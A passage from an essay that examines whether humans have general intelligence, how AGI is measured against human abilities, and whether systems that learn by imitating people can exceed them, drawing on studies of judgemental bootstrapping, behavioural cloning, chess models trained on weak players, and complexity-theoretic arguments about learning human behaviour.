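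On problems that involved continuing a series of letters, 48 people had an average generality of 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series, but were less general than most of the people because they failed on easy series with other patterns. In a test of recognising objects, humans were more general than macaques or any of six artificial neural networks. Across nearly all the tests, more capable people, animals and programs were not noticeably less general, although some psychologists had expected g to matter less among the most able.

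Generality is a better guide to one person's general ability than g, but it depends on how we measure difficulty. Suppose the subtraction pupil takes a test in which half the problems of each length need borrowing. With her faulty rule, she solves only the problems that don't. If we measure difficulty by the number of digits, she solves half the problems at each level and, like Ben, scores 0. If we measure it by the number of times she has to borrow, the same answers give her the highest possible generality, because she solves every problem at the lowest level and none above it.

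We could instead call a problem difficult if few people solve it, but then the measure would depend on a population again. Defining difficulty is even harder for general intelligence in the ordinary sense, because we would need to compare the difficulty of unlike tasks, such as solving a maze and settling a quarrel. The researchers mostly measured generality within one type of task at a time, so being very general at mazes may not mean being general at anything else.

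### Whether people are general at all

Some researchers think no human has general intelligence. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that human brains are specialised for human life. Babies are born with reflexes suited to having hands and a mouth, and a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems is better than another when averaged over all possible problems.

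Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives most of its weight to problems with no pattern. Our world is full of patterns, and a method that exploits them can succeed in many places. Human brains could still be much better at some of those patterns than others, so the theorem does not settle how general people are.

The same disagreement became public in December 2025, in an exchange reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, an AI researcher who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general to us. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot remember and search enough positions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise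 to some extent, but said that brains are roughly Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all.

LeCun then argued his side with three other researchers in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people have either universal or general intelligence. Universal intelligence, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, means acting well in all computable environments. By general intelligence, they take Hassabis to mean the capacity to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

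People are not universal learners in the strictest sense, because a brain cannot represent every possible rule. Suppose a problem consists of learning which settings of 47 switches turn on a lamp. There are $2^{47}$ settings, or about $1.4\times10^{14}$, and therefore $2^{2^{47}}$ possible rules. A brain with $10^{14}$ on-or-off connections has only $2^{10^{14}}$ arrangements, enough to represent a vanishingly small fraction of those rules. But nearly all of the rules are patternless lists of settings that nobody would want to learn, so people may still be able to solve many different kinds of problems in the world they live in.

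Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weaker than it sounds. Turing's clerk could follow the instructions of a chess program with pencil and paper, but someone else would have to write the program. If the program considers ten million positions before each move, and the clerk takes a minute over each position, she will need about 19 years to make one move.

Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is really good at chess, since an ordinary computer can beat him. This is an argument about capability, and losing to a computer at chess does not make Carlsen less general if he can also cook, drive and learn a new card game in ten minutes. LeCun's side would have to show that people fail at easy problems in some areas, as the programs for letter series did. Their example of echolocation supports them better, because bats do it easily and most people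 cannot do it. But bats also have ears suited to it, so what we lack may partly be the right ears rather than intelligence.

The strongest evidence for human generality is that people learn to do things that evolution cannot have directly prepared them for, such as reading and flying aeroplanes. Hassabis's examples, science and the 747, are less helpful for judging one person because thousands of people contributed to them. The ARC-AGI-3 test is better suited to this. It gives a player an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, human testers solve essentially all of the games.

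That result is for the testers as a group, and any one of them may have failed several games. People also designed the games, and they probably chose rules that other people would find natural. Solving the games is therefore good evidence that people can learn new things quickly, but only the kinds of things that human designers think of. Humans are also no longer the only ones who do well at these games. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves.

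Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn a wide range of remarkable skills, and Hassabis accepts that people specialise. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether "general" should mean "able to do many different kinds of things" or "able to do anything". In the ordinary sense of "general", many people have general intelligence to some degree, and we can collect evidence about a particular person by giving her problems that are new to her.

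### A standard taken from human tests

If people are general enough to serve as a model, one could use them to define general intelligence in machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts its categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human abilities into broad and narrow groups according to how test scores correlate across people. Each of its ten areas, which include mathematics, reasoning, working memory and hearing, contributes up to 10% of the total score.

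On this scale, GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores, although several newer models had appeared.

Hendrycks and colleagues use 100% to represent someone who has mastered all the areas they test, which goes beyond having a college degree and does not describe any actual person or an average one. They chose the areas, the tasks and the weights, so human data supplied the categories but did not determine how much each ability counts towards general intelligence. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests giving 14% to reasoning and 6% to speed, with the other weights in between. With those weights, GPT-5 would score about 64% for the same answers.

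The categories may not suit machines either. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that human categories can help testers cover a wide range of tasks, but that this does not show that abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people. Krakauer found that a single component explained 90% of the variation between 19 AI models on five tests, much more than is usual for people. He notes that newer models tend to be better at everything, which inflates the correlations. When he analysed four recent models on four tests, the figure fell to 64%, though four models are too few to establish much.

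Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the area scores because strength in one area can hide a complete failure in another. He instead combines a range of averages that penalise weak areas increasingly heavily, which lowers GPT-4's score to 7% and GPT-5's to 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that the total could mislead, and they recommend reporting each area's score alongside it.

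Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, but his remedy gives strange results for people. A deaf woman who scores zero in hearing and full marks in every other area would get 90% from Hendrycks and colleagues, but less than 40% from Fourati's formula. Nobody who knew her would think her deafness had taken away more than half of her general intelligence.

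## Whether the abstraction can outperform the people it came from

Nobody scores 100% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use for general intelligence. Anyone who infers an ability at that level from human behaviour therefore has to explain how an abstraction could outperform the people it came from. Psychologists have known of a modest example since the 1960s, in which a simple formula built to imitate one expert's judgements predicts the facts better than the expert does.

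### A formula that copies a clinician

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The psychologists saw only each patient's eleven scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics that had already diagnosed them, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

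For each psychologist, he chose eleven weights, one per score, to bring the weighted total as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses, so the weights describe only how the psychologist tended to use the scores. Yet the formulas predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did. The average psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the average formula's predictions at 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on.

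A formula might have an unfair advantage on the patients used to build it, so Goldberg also built formulas from a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest. These formulas won 79% of the comparisons. Formulas built from only a tenth of the cases won 72%.

His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is bored, tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on different days, but a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. The formula is much like a description of the subtraction pupil that leaves out her slips, except that Goldberg could build and test the idealised version.

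### The lens model equation

Researchers in this field use a framework called the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge sees some cues, such as test scores, and uses them to estimate something she cannot see, such as a diagnosis. From the same cues, we can work out the weighted total that best predicts the truth, and another that best predicts her judgements. The correlation between her judgements and the truth is then

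$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

$R_e$ is how well the best formula predicts the truth, which depends on how informative the cues are. $R_s$ is how well her own formula predicts her judgements, usually called her consistency. $G$ is how closely the two formulas agree. $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it is positive if she knows something useful that her formula misses.

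If we replace the judge with her formula, her policy is applied with perfect consistency and no outside knowledge is used, so the formula's correlation with the outcome is $G R_e$. Suppose the cues predict the outcome at 0.7, the judge applies her policy with consistency 0.6, and her policy matches the best one at 0.9. If she has no valid knowledge outside the formula, her judgments correlate with the outcome at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38, while her formula's predictions correlate with it at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

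The formula loses when her extra knowledge outweighs her inconsistency, that is, when

$$C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} > G\,R_e\,(1-R_s).$$

In this example $C$ would have to exceed 0.44, which is high. If her consistency were 0.95, $C$ would only have to exceed 0.14. Goldberg's psychologists had an average consistency of 0.77 and an average $C$ of 0.08, and they would have needed a $C$ of about 0.13 to match their formulas.

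Consistency in this sense can be low for reasons other than slips. A psychologist might faithfully follow a complicated rule, such as treating one score as alarming only when another is low. A weighted total cannot represent that rule, so her $R_s$ will be low even if she never slips, and the formula will discard her rule along with any slips.

Copying her also leaves $G$ unchanged. If she gives too much weight to a useless score, the formula will do so in every case. If her policy is negatively related to the truth, with a $G$ of −0.2 in the example above, she scores −0.08 and her formula scores −0.14, because it repeats her mistake more consistently. Likewise, a formula fitted to the subtraction pupil's answers would always give 263 for 205 − 68. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that misconceptions shared by judges will survive in the model.

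### How often the formula wins

Psychologists call this method judgemental bootstrapping. Robyn Dawes tried it on admissions to graduate school. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists his study as 111 decisions by one committee, with four pieces of information about each applicant. The correlation with later ratings of the students was 0.06 higher for the formula that copied the committee than for the committee itself. Academic staff gave those ratings, so the formula was better at predicting other academics' opinions, which may not be quite the same as predicting who would do well.

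Larger collections of studies give gains of a similar size. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, many of them laboratory tasks. Judges averaged 0.55 and their formulas 0.64. Kaufmann and Wittmann limited their analysis to 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and gave the judges no feedback. The average gain was 0.07, but it was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. They count 42 of the 52 tasks as wins for the formula, but the values in their table, rounded to two decimal places, give 35 wins, 6 ties and 11 losses. In a smaller set of studies, correcting for measurement error raised the average gain to 0.23, but that is an estimate of what perfect measurements would show.

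The formula usually outperforms the judges, though it outperforms experts only slightly. It did worst against clinicians and students who estimated people's IQ from the Rorschach inkblot test, trailing them by 0.14 to 0.19. It also did worse than managers who predicted which life-insurance salesmen would succeed and people who interpreted lie-detector charts, and it tied with weather forecasters on temperature and rainfall.

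Some of the losses probably occur because judges notice things that researchers did not put in the formula. Karelaia and Hogarth found that $C$ averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges ready-made cue values, and 0.13 when judges had to assess or find the cues themselves. An expert who can look for evidence has an advantage over a formula with a fixed list of inputs, because the expert can use information that is not on the list.

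It is also not entirely clear what the formula takes from the expert. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even formulas with random weights did better than real judges, provided that each cue counted in the right direction. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes later treated copying a judge as just one of several ways to choose weights that are not the best but still beat clinical intuition. Perhaps most of the gain comes from adding up sensible cues consistently, and the expert contributes only the knowledge of which cues matter and in which direction each should count.

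An experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, supports this suspicion. They taught people a rule in which the size, shape and colour of an object affected each other's importance. One person's judgements eventually correlated with the right answers at 0.84. A weighted total fitted to those judgements reached 0.89, although a weighted total cannot express a rule of that kind. We should therefore be careful about calling such a formula the person's competence.

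### Autopilots that fly more smoothly than the pilot

Sammut et al. (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, tried a more flexible model than a weighted total. They recorded people flying a simulated aircraft and used a program to turn the records into rules for an autopilot. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the method. Three people each flew the same route thirty times, from take-off through two turns to landing. The simulator recorded about 90,000 control movements, along with the plane's speed, height, angle and other readings from shortly before each one. The program used one pilot's flights at a time to build a set of branching rules for each control in each stage of the flight. One take-off rule, for example, was to pull the stick back hard if the plane was moving and the nose was not yet up.

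The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly. Donald Michie and colleagues had already noticed in 1990 that programs trained on human operators can be steadier than the operators, and called this the clean-up effect. Later autopilots for a simulated F-16 fighter also kept tighter control than the person whose flights supplied the data.

Bain and Sammut think the effect comes from pruning, in which the program cuts off branches that explain very few of the recorded actions. When a pilot's attention wanders and she has to correct the plane's course, her movements follow no regular pattern, so they end up on small branches that the program removes. The program keeps the large branches, which contain her regular habits.

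This separates slips from the rest of the pilot's behaviour without anyone marking them, but the researchers used an outside standard to decide how far to prune. They pruned until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest set of rules that could still control it. They also divided the flight into stages themselves and wrote the instructions for moving from one to the next.

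The autopilots could also fail entirely in situations unlike any in the recordings, because their rules linked situations directly to actions and included nothing about what the actions were for. A human pilot blown off course still knows she wants to reach the runway. The copy was therefore better than the pilot at flights she had already made but worse at new ones, the opposite of what we would want from an abstraction of her general intelligence.

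### What a vote removes

With many people instead of one, we can remove slips by letting them vote. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3\times0.6^2\times0.4 = 0.648.$$

The vote is right 64.8% of the time, which is more often than any single judge. With 101 judges, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges makes it worse.

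Independence matters just as much. If the three judges had the same teacher and are wrong about exactly the same questions, their vote is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can get the most votes with much less than half the total. Suppose ten pupils in a class of thirty answer 137 to 205 − 68. If no more than three of the other twenty give the same wrong answer, 137 is still the most common answer. But if all twenty subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, they all answer 263, which is then twice as common as 137.

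Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, and the averages correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35. That was better than the typical psychologist (0.28) and the typical formula (0.31), but worse than the best psychologist (0.39). A formula fitted to the average ratings scored 0.33, slightly below the ratings themselves, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the slips the formula would have corrected. Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best psychologist without the diagnoses. Neither consistency nor agreement with the group was a reliable guide.

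### A chess program trained on weak players

Chess is a good place to test whether an imitator can outperform the people it imitates, because ratings measure how well people play. Several programs have already been built to imitate human players. Maia, for example, is a family of neural networks, each trained on the games of people in a narrow band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000.

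In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program trained only on weak players' games could play better than all of those players. They started from about a billion games on the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each was a small language model that processed games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict what came next. It was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers first rated the chess program Stockfish at three strengths by playing it against Maia, then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at those strengths. A model that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game.

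The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. A language model gives each possible continuation a probability $p_i$, and normally picks one at random with those probabilities. Temperature $\tau$ changes them to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

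Suppose that in some position 40% of players make a good move, and three different blunders attract 20% each. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and close to 0 it nearly always does. Low temperature therefore works like a vote in which the most common move wins. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the players face the same positions equally often, the model needs some such step to outperform the best of them. A model that reproduces the mixture of their moves will only do as well as their average.

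For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If different players blunder in different positions, or in different ways, the vote avoids nearly all the blunders.

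Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players were too alike. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a player rated 1500 with added noise, but a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000, because players rated 1500 share the same gaps in understanding. In positions that came up often, moves did vary less in the games up to 1500 than in the games up to 1000. This explanation is plausible, but all three models ended up at about the same level, so a simpler explanation may be that a model of that size can't play above 1500 without seeing the board.

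The idea of a vote also fits chess only loosely. After about fifteen moves, nearly every position is new, so no group of players has voted on it. The model has to estimate what players would have done from what they did in similar positions, so its play depends partly on its inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what a human expert could devise.

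### Combining what different people know

Voting is one of several ways a group can do better than its members. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. To test each one, they made up facts about fictional people and places, so that no language model could have learned them already. They then created artificial experts, each with correct information about some of the facts and false information about others, trained language models on the experts' writing, and checked how many facts the models got right.

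In skill denoising, each expert was right about a fixed share of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. With a hundred experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at low temperature. As with the twenty pupils, the experts had different false beliefs, so the correct answer could still get the most votes.

In skill selection, non-experts may share a misconception, so a vote can fail. The model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of questions on law and 20% of questions on computing, and a programmer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each gets 55%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that reproduces the mixture will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76% of the time. If each writes half the text on both subjects, the model will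 be right 55% of the time, the same as the lawyer and the programmer.

Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two people $a$ and $b$ can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\bigr]>0,$$

where $r$ is how well each person does on a question and $g$ is the share of the text about it that each one wrote. In other words, the better-informed person has to be the one who writes more. The condition isn't sufficient, because if the lawyer knew more about everything and also wrote more, mixing in the programmer's answers would only do harm. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts who mostly kept to their subjects.

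In the example about law and computing, the model outperforms both people even though one or the other could answer every question it answers. The usual test compares average scores, so a model can pass it through breadth alone. A chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky covers more subjects than almost anyone, but that does not show it can answer more questions about cryptography than a good cryptographer.

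The third kind, skill generalisation, requires an answer that nobody in the group has. Suppose one person knows only who composed a song and another knows only where that composer was born. A model trained on both people's writing might be able to work out where the song's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues gave a model 80,000 examples of such two-step questions in which one expert knew both facts, then tested it on questions that needed facts from two different experts. It got 34% right, compared with about 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the place that comes up most often. More varied wording raised the score to 37%.

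The effect is real but weak, especially since the models knew nearly all of the separate facts. They did much better, at over 60%, when they wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing it out turns the problem back into skill selection, because naming the composer and looking up a birthplace are each things some expert could do. So the hardest of the three kinds of improvement became easier when the model broke it into pieces, much as Christiano hoped a person could do by consulting copies of herself.

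These experiments also make the problem easier than in real life. The researchers decided which facts were true and made sure that errors were independent or that experts kept to their subjects. But people on the internet often write the most about subjects on which they are confidently wrong. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, which means acquiring an ability that no combination of the sources contains.

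### What the language models of 2026 show

The strongest language models of 2026 do better than most human experts on many tests, but this advantage may come from reinforcement learning rather than from learning to predict text. Their makers train them in at least two stages. A model first learns to predict text, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds, for example when its program passes a set of tests or its answer to a mathematical problem is correct.

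Zhang and colleagues set this later training aside by assuming that a model's knowledge and abilities already come from prediction. The assumption was harmless in their chess experiment, because their models had no later training, but we cannot make it about the latest models. To find out what imitation contributed, researchers would need to test those models before the reinforcement stage and know how skilled the writers of the training text were. Chess players have ratings, so it is easy to remove those above 1000 from a collection of games, but nobody has ratings for everyone who has written about mathematics.

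The chess program AlphaZero became far stronger than earlier programs and human players, but it learned from the results of games against itself, so its strength is not evidence about an ability hidden in human play. The same is true of a language model to the extent that it improved through rewards.

### Whether human data sets a ceiling

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that imitation "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence", as quoted in *DeepMind built an AI that invents*. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they want systems that act in the world and learn from what happens. Silver repeated the claim in an April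 2026 WIRED interview, which *The Shape of the Ask* discusses.

The chess experiment counts against the strongest reading of this claim, since two of the models played better than anyone in their training data. The best individual's level is therefore not a general ceiling. But a rating of 1500 is far below that of a strong human player, and the third model only matched its sources. Silver and Sutton could fairly say that they would expect this, because imitation removes people's slips and then has nothing left to improve.

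Yudkowsky's and Sutskever's arguments about prediction imply that the data puts no ceiling on the task, but Silver and Sutton's claim is about what training on the data will achieve. I find it more persuasive to reply that a system could combine what people already know, because what they have written down has consequences that nobody has worked out. In mathematics, a short list of textbook axioms is enough to prove theorems that no one has thought of. A system limited to what follows from human knowledge could therefore go far beyond what any human knows. The results on two-step questions are a reason for caution, because models that knew both facts usually failed to combine them unless they wrote out the steps. A long proof needs thousands of steps, and a system that only imitates people has no independent way to tell when a step is wrong.

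Some developers hope to escape the limit by training models on text from other models. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*, Sutton objects that nobody can produce synthetic data about other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world leaves nearly all of it out. Someone also has to decide what data to produce, so the data still depends on human judgement. These objections are good when the subject is people or nature, but much weaker when it is subtraction. A short program can produce as many correct subtraction examples as anyone wants, though whoever writes it has to know how to subtract.

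*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), which largely agrees with Silver and Sutton, describes them as arguing that a system which only imitates people cannot "reliably discover what lies beyond" human knowledge. The word "reliably" makes this easier to accept, because a model of human writing may well come up with a new idea but needs some way to distinguish it from the many new ideas that are wrong. It could test the idea with an experiment or in a game of chess, just as the subtraction pupil can check her answer by counting coins, if she thinks to do so.

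## Whether human behaviour can feasibly be learned from samples

To go beyond human behaviour by learning from it, a system must first be able to learn that behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that no machine could learn it in a realistic amount of time.

Learning a task from examples may take a manageable amount of data but an impossible amount of computing. Suppose a program a million bits long would reproduce everything the subtraction pupil does. After 70 million examples, almost certainly every program of that length that is wrong about her more than 1% of the time would have failed at least once, so any that still fit the data would be at least 99% right in similar situations. But a computer that checked the programs one by one might have to go through $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of them, a number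 with about 300,000 digits, so a learner needs a much quicker way to search.

### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a system that behaves like a human being. To make the task as easy as they can, they let Ingenia use error-free data and any learning method, including those not yet invented. They also assume that human thinking is a kind of computation, so at least one suitable program exists.

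A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ binary digits, which might encode a subtraction problem or a description of a quarrel. A behaviour $b$ is another binary string. Ingenia collects pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which comes from the mind of one person or of a finite group. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that people might show in situation $s$. Ingenia has to find an algorithm $A$, written as a program no longer than $K$, such that

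$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\bigl[A(s)\in B_s\bigr]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance that a random guess is something a person might do, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat that chance. The margin may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $1/n^2$. If a situation takes 10,000 binary digits to describe, roughly a couple of hundred words of text, and people always choose one of two possible behaviours, an algorithm that is right 50.000001% of the time would be good enough. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not vanishingly small.

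This target requires an algorithm to answer as people do, even when they are wrong. If some pupils in a class answer 137 to 205 − 68 and others answer 263, both answers are in $B_s$, so an algorithm that always writes 263 meets the target as well as one that subtracts correctly.

### Telling a pattern from noise

The proof uses a different problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance and admit is somewhat unnatural. Someone supplies strings of $n$ binary digits, each with a 0 or 1 attached, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program no longer than $k$ predicts the attached digit every time, or no program of that length predicts it with a probability greater than

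$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}},$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=\tfrac12$, the second term is about $8\times10^{-31}$, so "no better than chance" is nearly exact. The problem is to say which of the two is true.

The two possibilities are very different, but they can be hard to tell apart because a simple program can produce output that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the program. Ciphers work this way. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard. An efficient method for solving it would therefore lead to efficient methods for many other problems, including many in scheduling and logistics, for which nobody has found one. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, although nobody has proved it.

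The proof now supposes that Ingenia has an efficient learning method, and uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the attached digits as behaviours, and set Ingenia's limit $K$ equal to $k$.
2. Run the learning method on samples, which gives an algorithm $A$.
3. Test $A$ on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the learning and testing many times, and keep the algorithm with the best result.
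5. If that algorithm clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program can do better than chance.

The procedure repeats the learning method because it may fail on most runs. If it succeeds once in a hundred runs, the chance that it fails in all of 500 runs is less than 1%. When a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method must eventually find something better than chance, because that is all the target requires. When no program can beat chance, the method cannot find one, and testing on fresh samples reveals any algorithm that merely fitted the old ones. So if Ingenia's learning method were efficient, the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently and with high probability. Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, so Ingenia cannot have an efficient learning method.

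Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They say that if a system seems very human-like, nobody has tested it critically enough. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language or reasoning, because each of these also deals with an unlimited range of situations. They also do not think engineers could get round the theorem by modelling the mind piece by piece, because efficient ways to model and combine the pieces would add up to an efficient way to model the whole.

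### One distribution or all of them

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that $\mathcal{D}$ has two meanings in this argument. When the argument introduces Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Ingenia's method might learn from human data and fail on the strange data that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and then step 5 would give wrong answers. The proof's requirement is like expecting a teacher who can work out any child's faulty subtraction from a page of sums to be able to break ciphers too.

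If we read $\mathcal{D}$ as any distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable rule. Computer scientists had accepted that for decades, and it does not establish whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a family of puzzles that is hard in general, even though some puzzles in the family are easy.

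Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be feasible. Its mathematics does not depend on the behaviours being human, so we could replace them with the labels that people gave to photographs in the ImageNet collection. The argument would then prove that no efficient method can learn to recognise those photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. He adds that the same argument would make even telling bright images from dark ones intractable.

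Van Rooij and colleagues say that because Ingenia has perfect data, the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy replies that their version of the task is easier in some ways but may be much harder in another, because the method must cope with every distribution. I think this objection succeeds, but it leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, as Guerzhoy says.

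The low target gives another reason to doubt that the theorem describes people. A program that knew only how people answer a few common questions, and guessed the rest, would already do slightly better than chance. Success at one length cannot refute the theorem, because it is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish how hard the task is at the lengths people actually deal with.

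### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically, because a proof cannot use unstated properties. Saying that a computer could sample it efficiently is not enough, since that is also true of sources of gibberish that no human would write.

A defender might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and it might be impossible to learn to do this from the messages and their coded versions alone. Guerzhoy doubts that such a result would be interesting. The task might become much easier if the learner could also see the written working, and failure is unsurprising when we deliberately hide the working or the secret key. He adds that the learner may already have seen a computer program for the cipher, since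 people mostly carry out procedures that someone has written down.

The remaining obstacle to a proof of impossibility is inductive bias. The network that learned to recognise photographs had a structure suited to images, and a blind search through all possible programs would have failed. A learner whose bias suited human behaviour might also succeed. VanLehn's work on pupils learning subtraction suggests that such a bias would be useful, since many rules fit a child's lessons but no child seems to adopt them. Nobody knows whether a good enough bias exists for human behaviour in general, but a proof of impossibility would have to rule it out.

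Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) without answering this objection. They wrote that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. They conceded in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on well-circumscribed tasks. They claim that no system can do so across all the situations people face.

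High scores on AI tests do not settle that claim. Most of these tests reward correct answers, so a system that always answers 137 to 205 − 68 will score better than the pupil but resemble her less. A test of resemblance would have to check whether a system makes the same mistakes as people and has difficulty with the same problems. But the paper that presents the theorem also refers to "human-level" systems, and test scores are relevant to that description. A machine could solve as many kinds of problem as a person by quite different methods, and a theorem about matching human behaviour would not apply to it.

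### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a positive theorem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They designed a program that watches a person, the demonstrator, and gradually takes over from her, asking her what to do when it is unsure. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner could start again after each mistake. Theirs does not, and it allows the demonstrator's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened so far.

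The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each one a weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts, and considers only the hypotheses with enough weight. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator instead.

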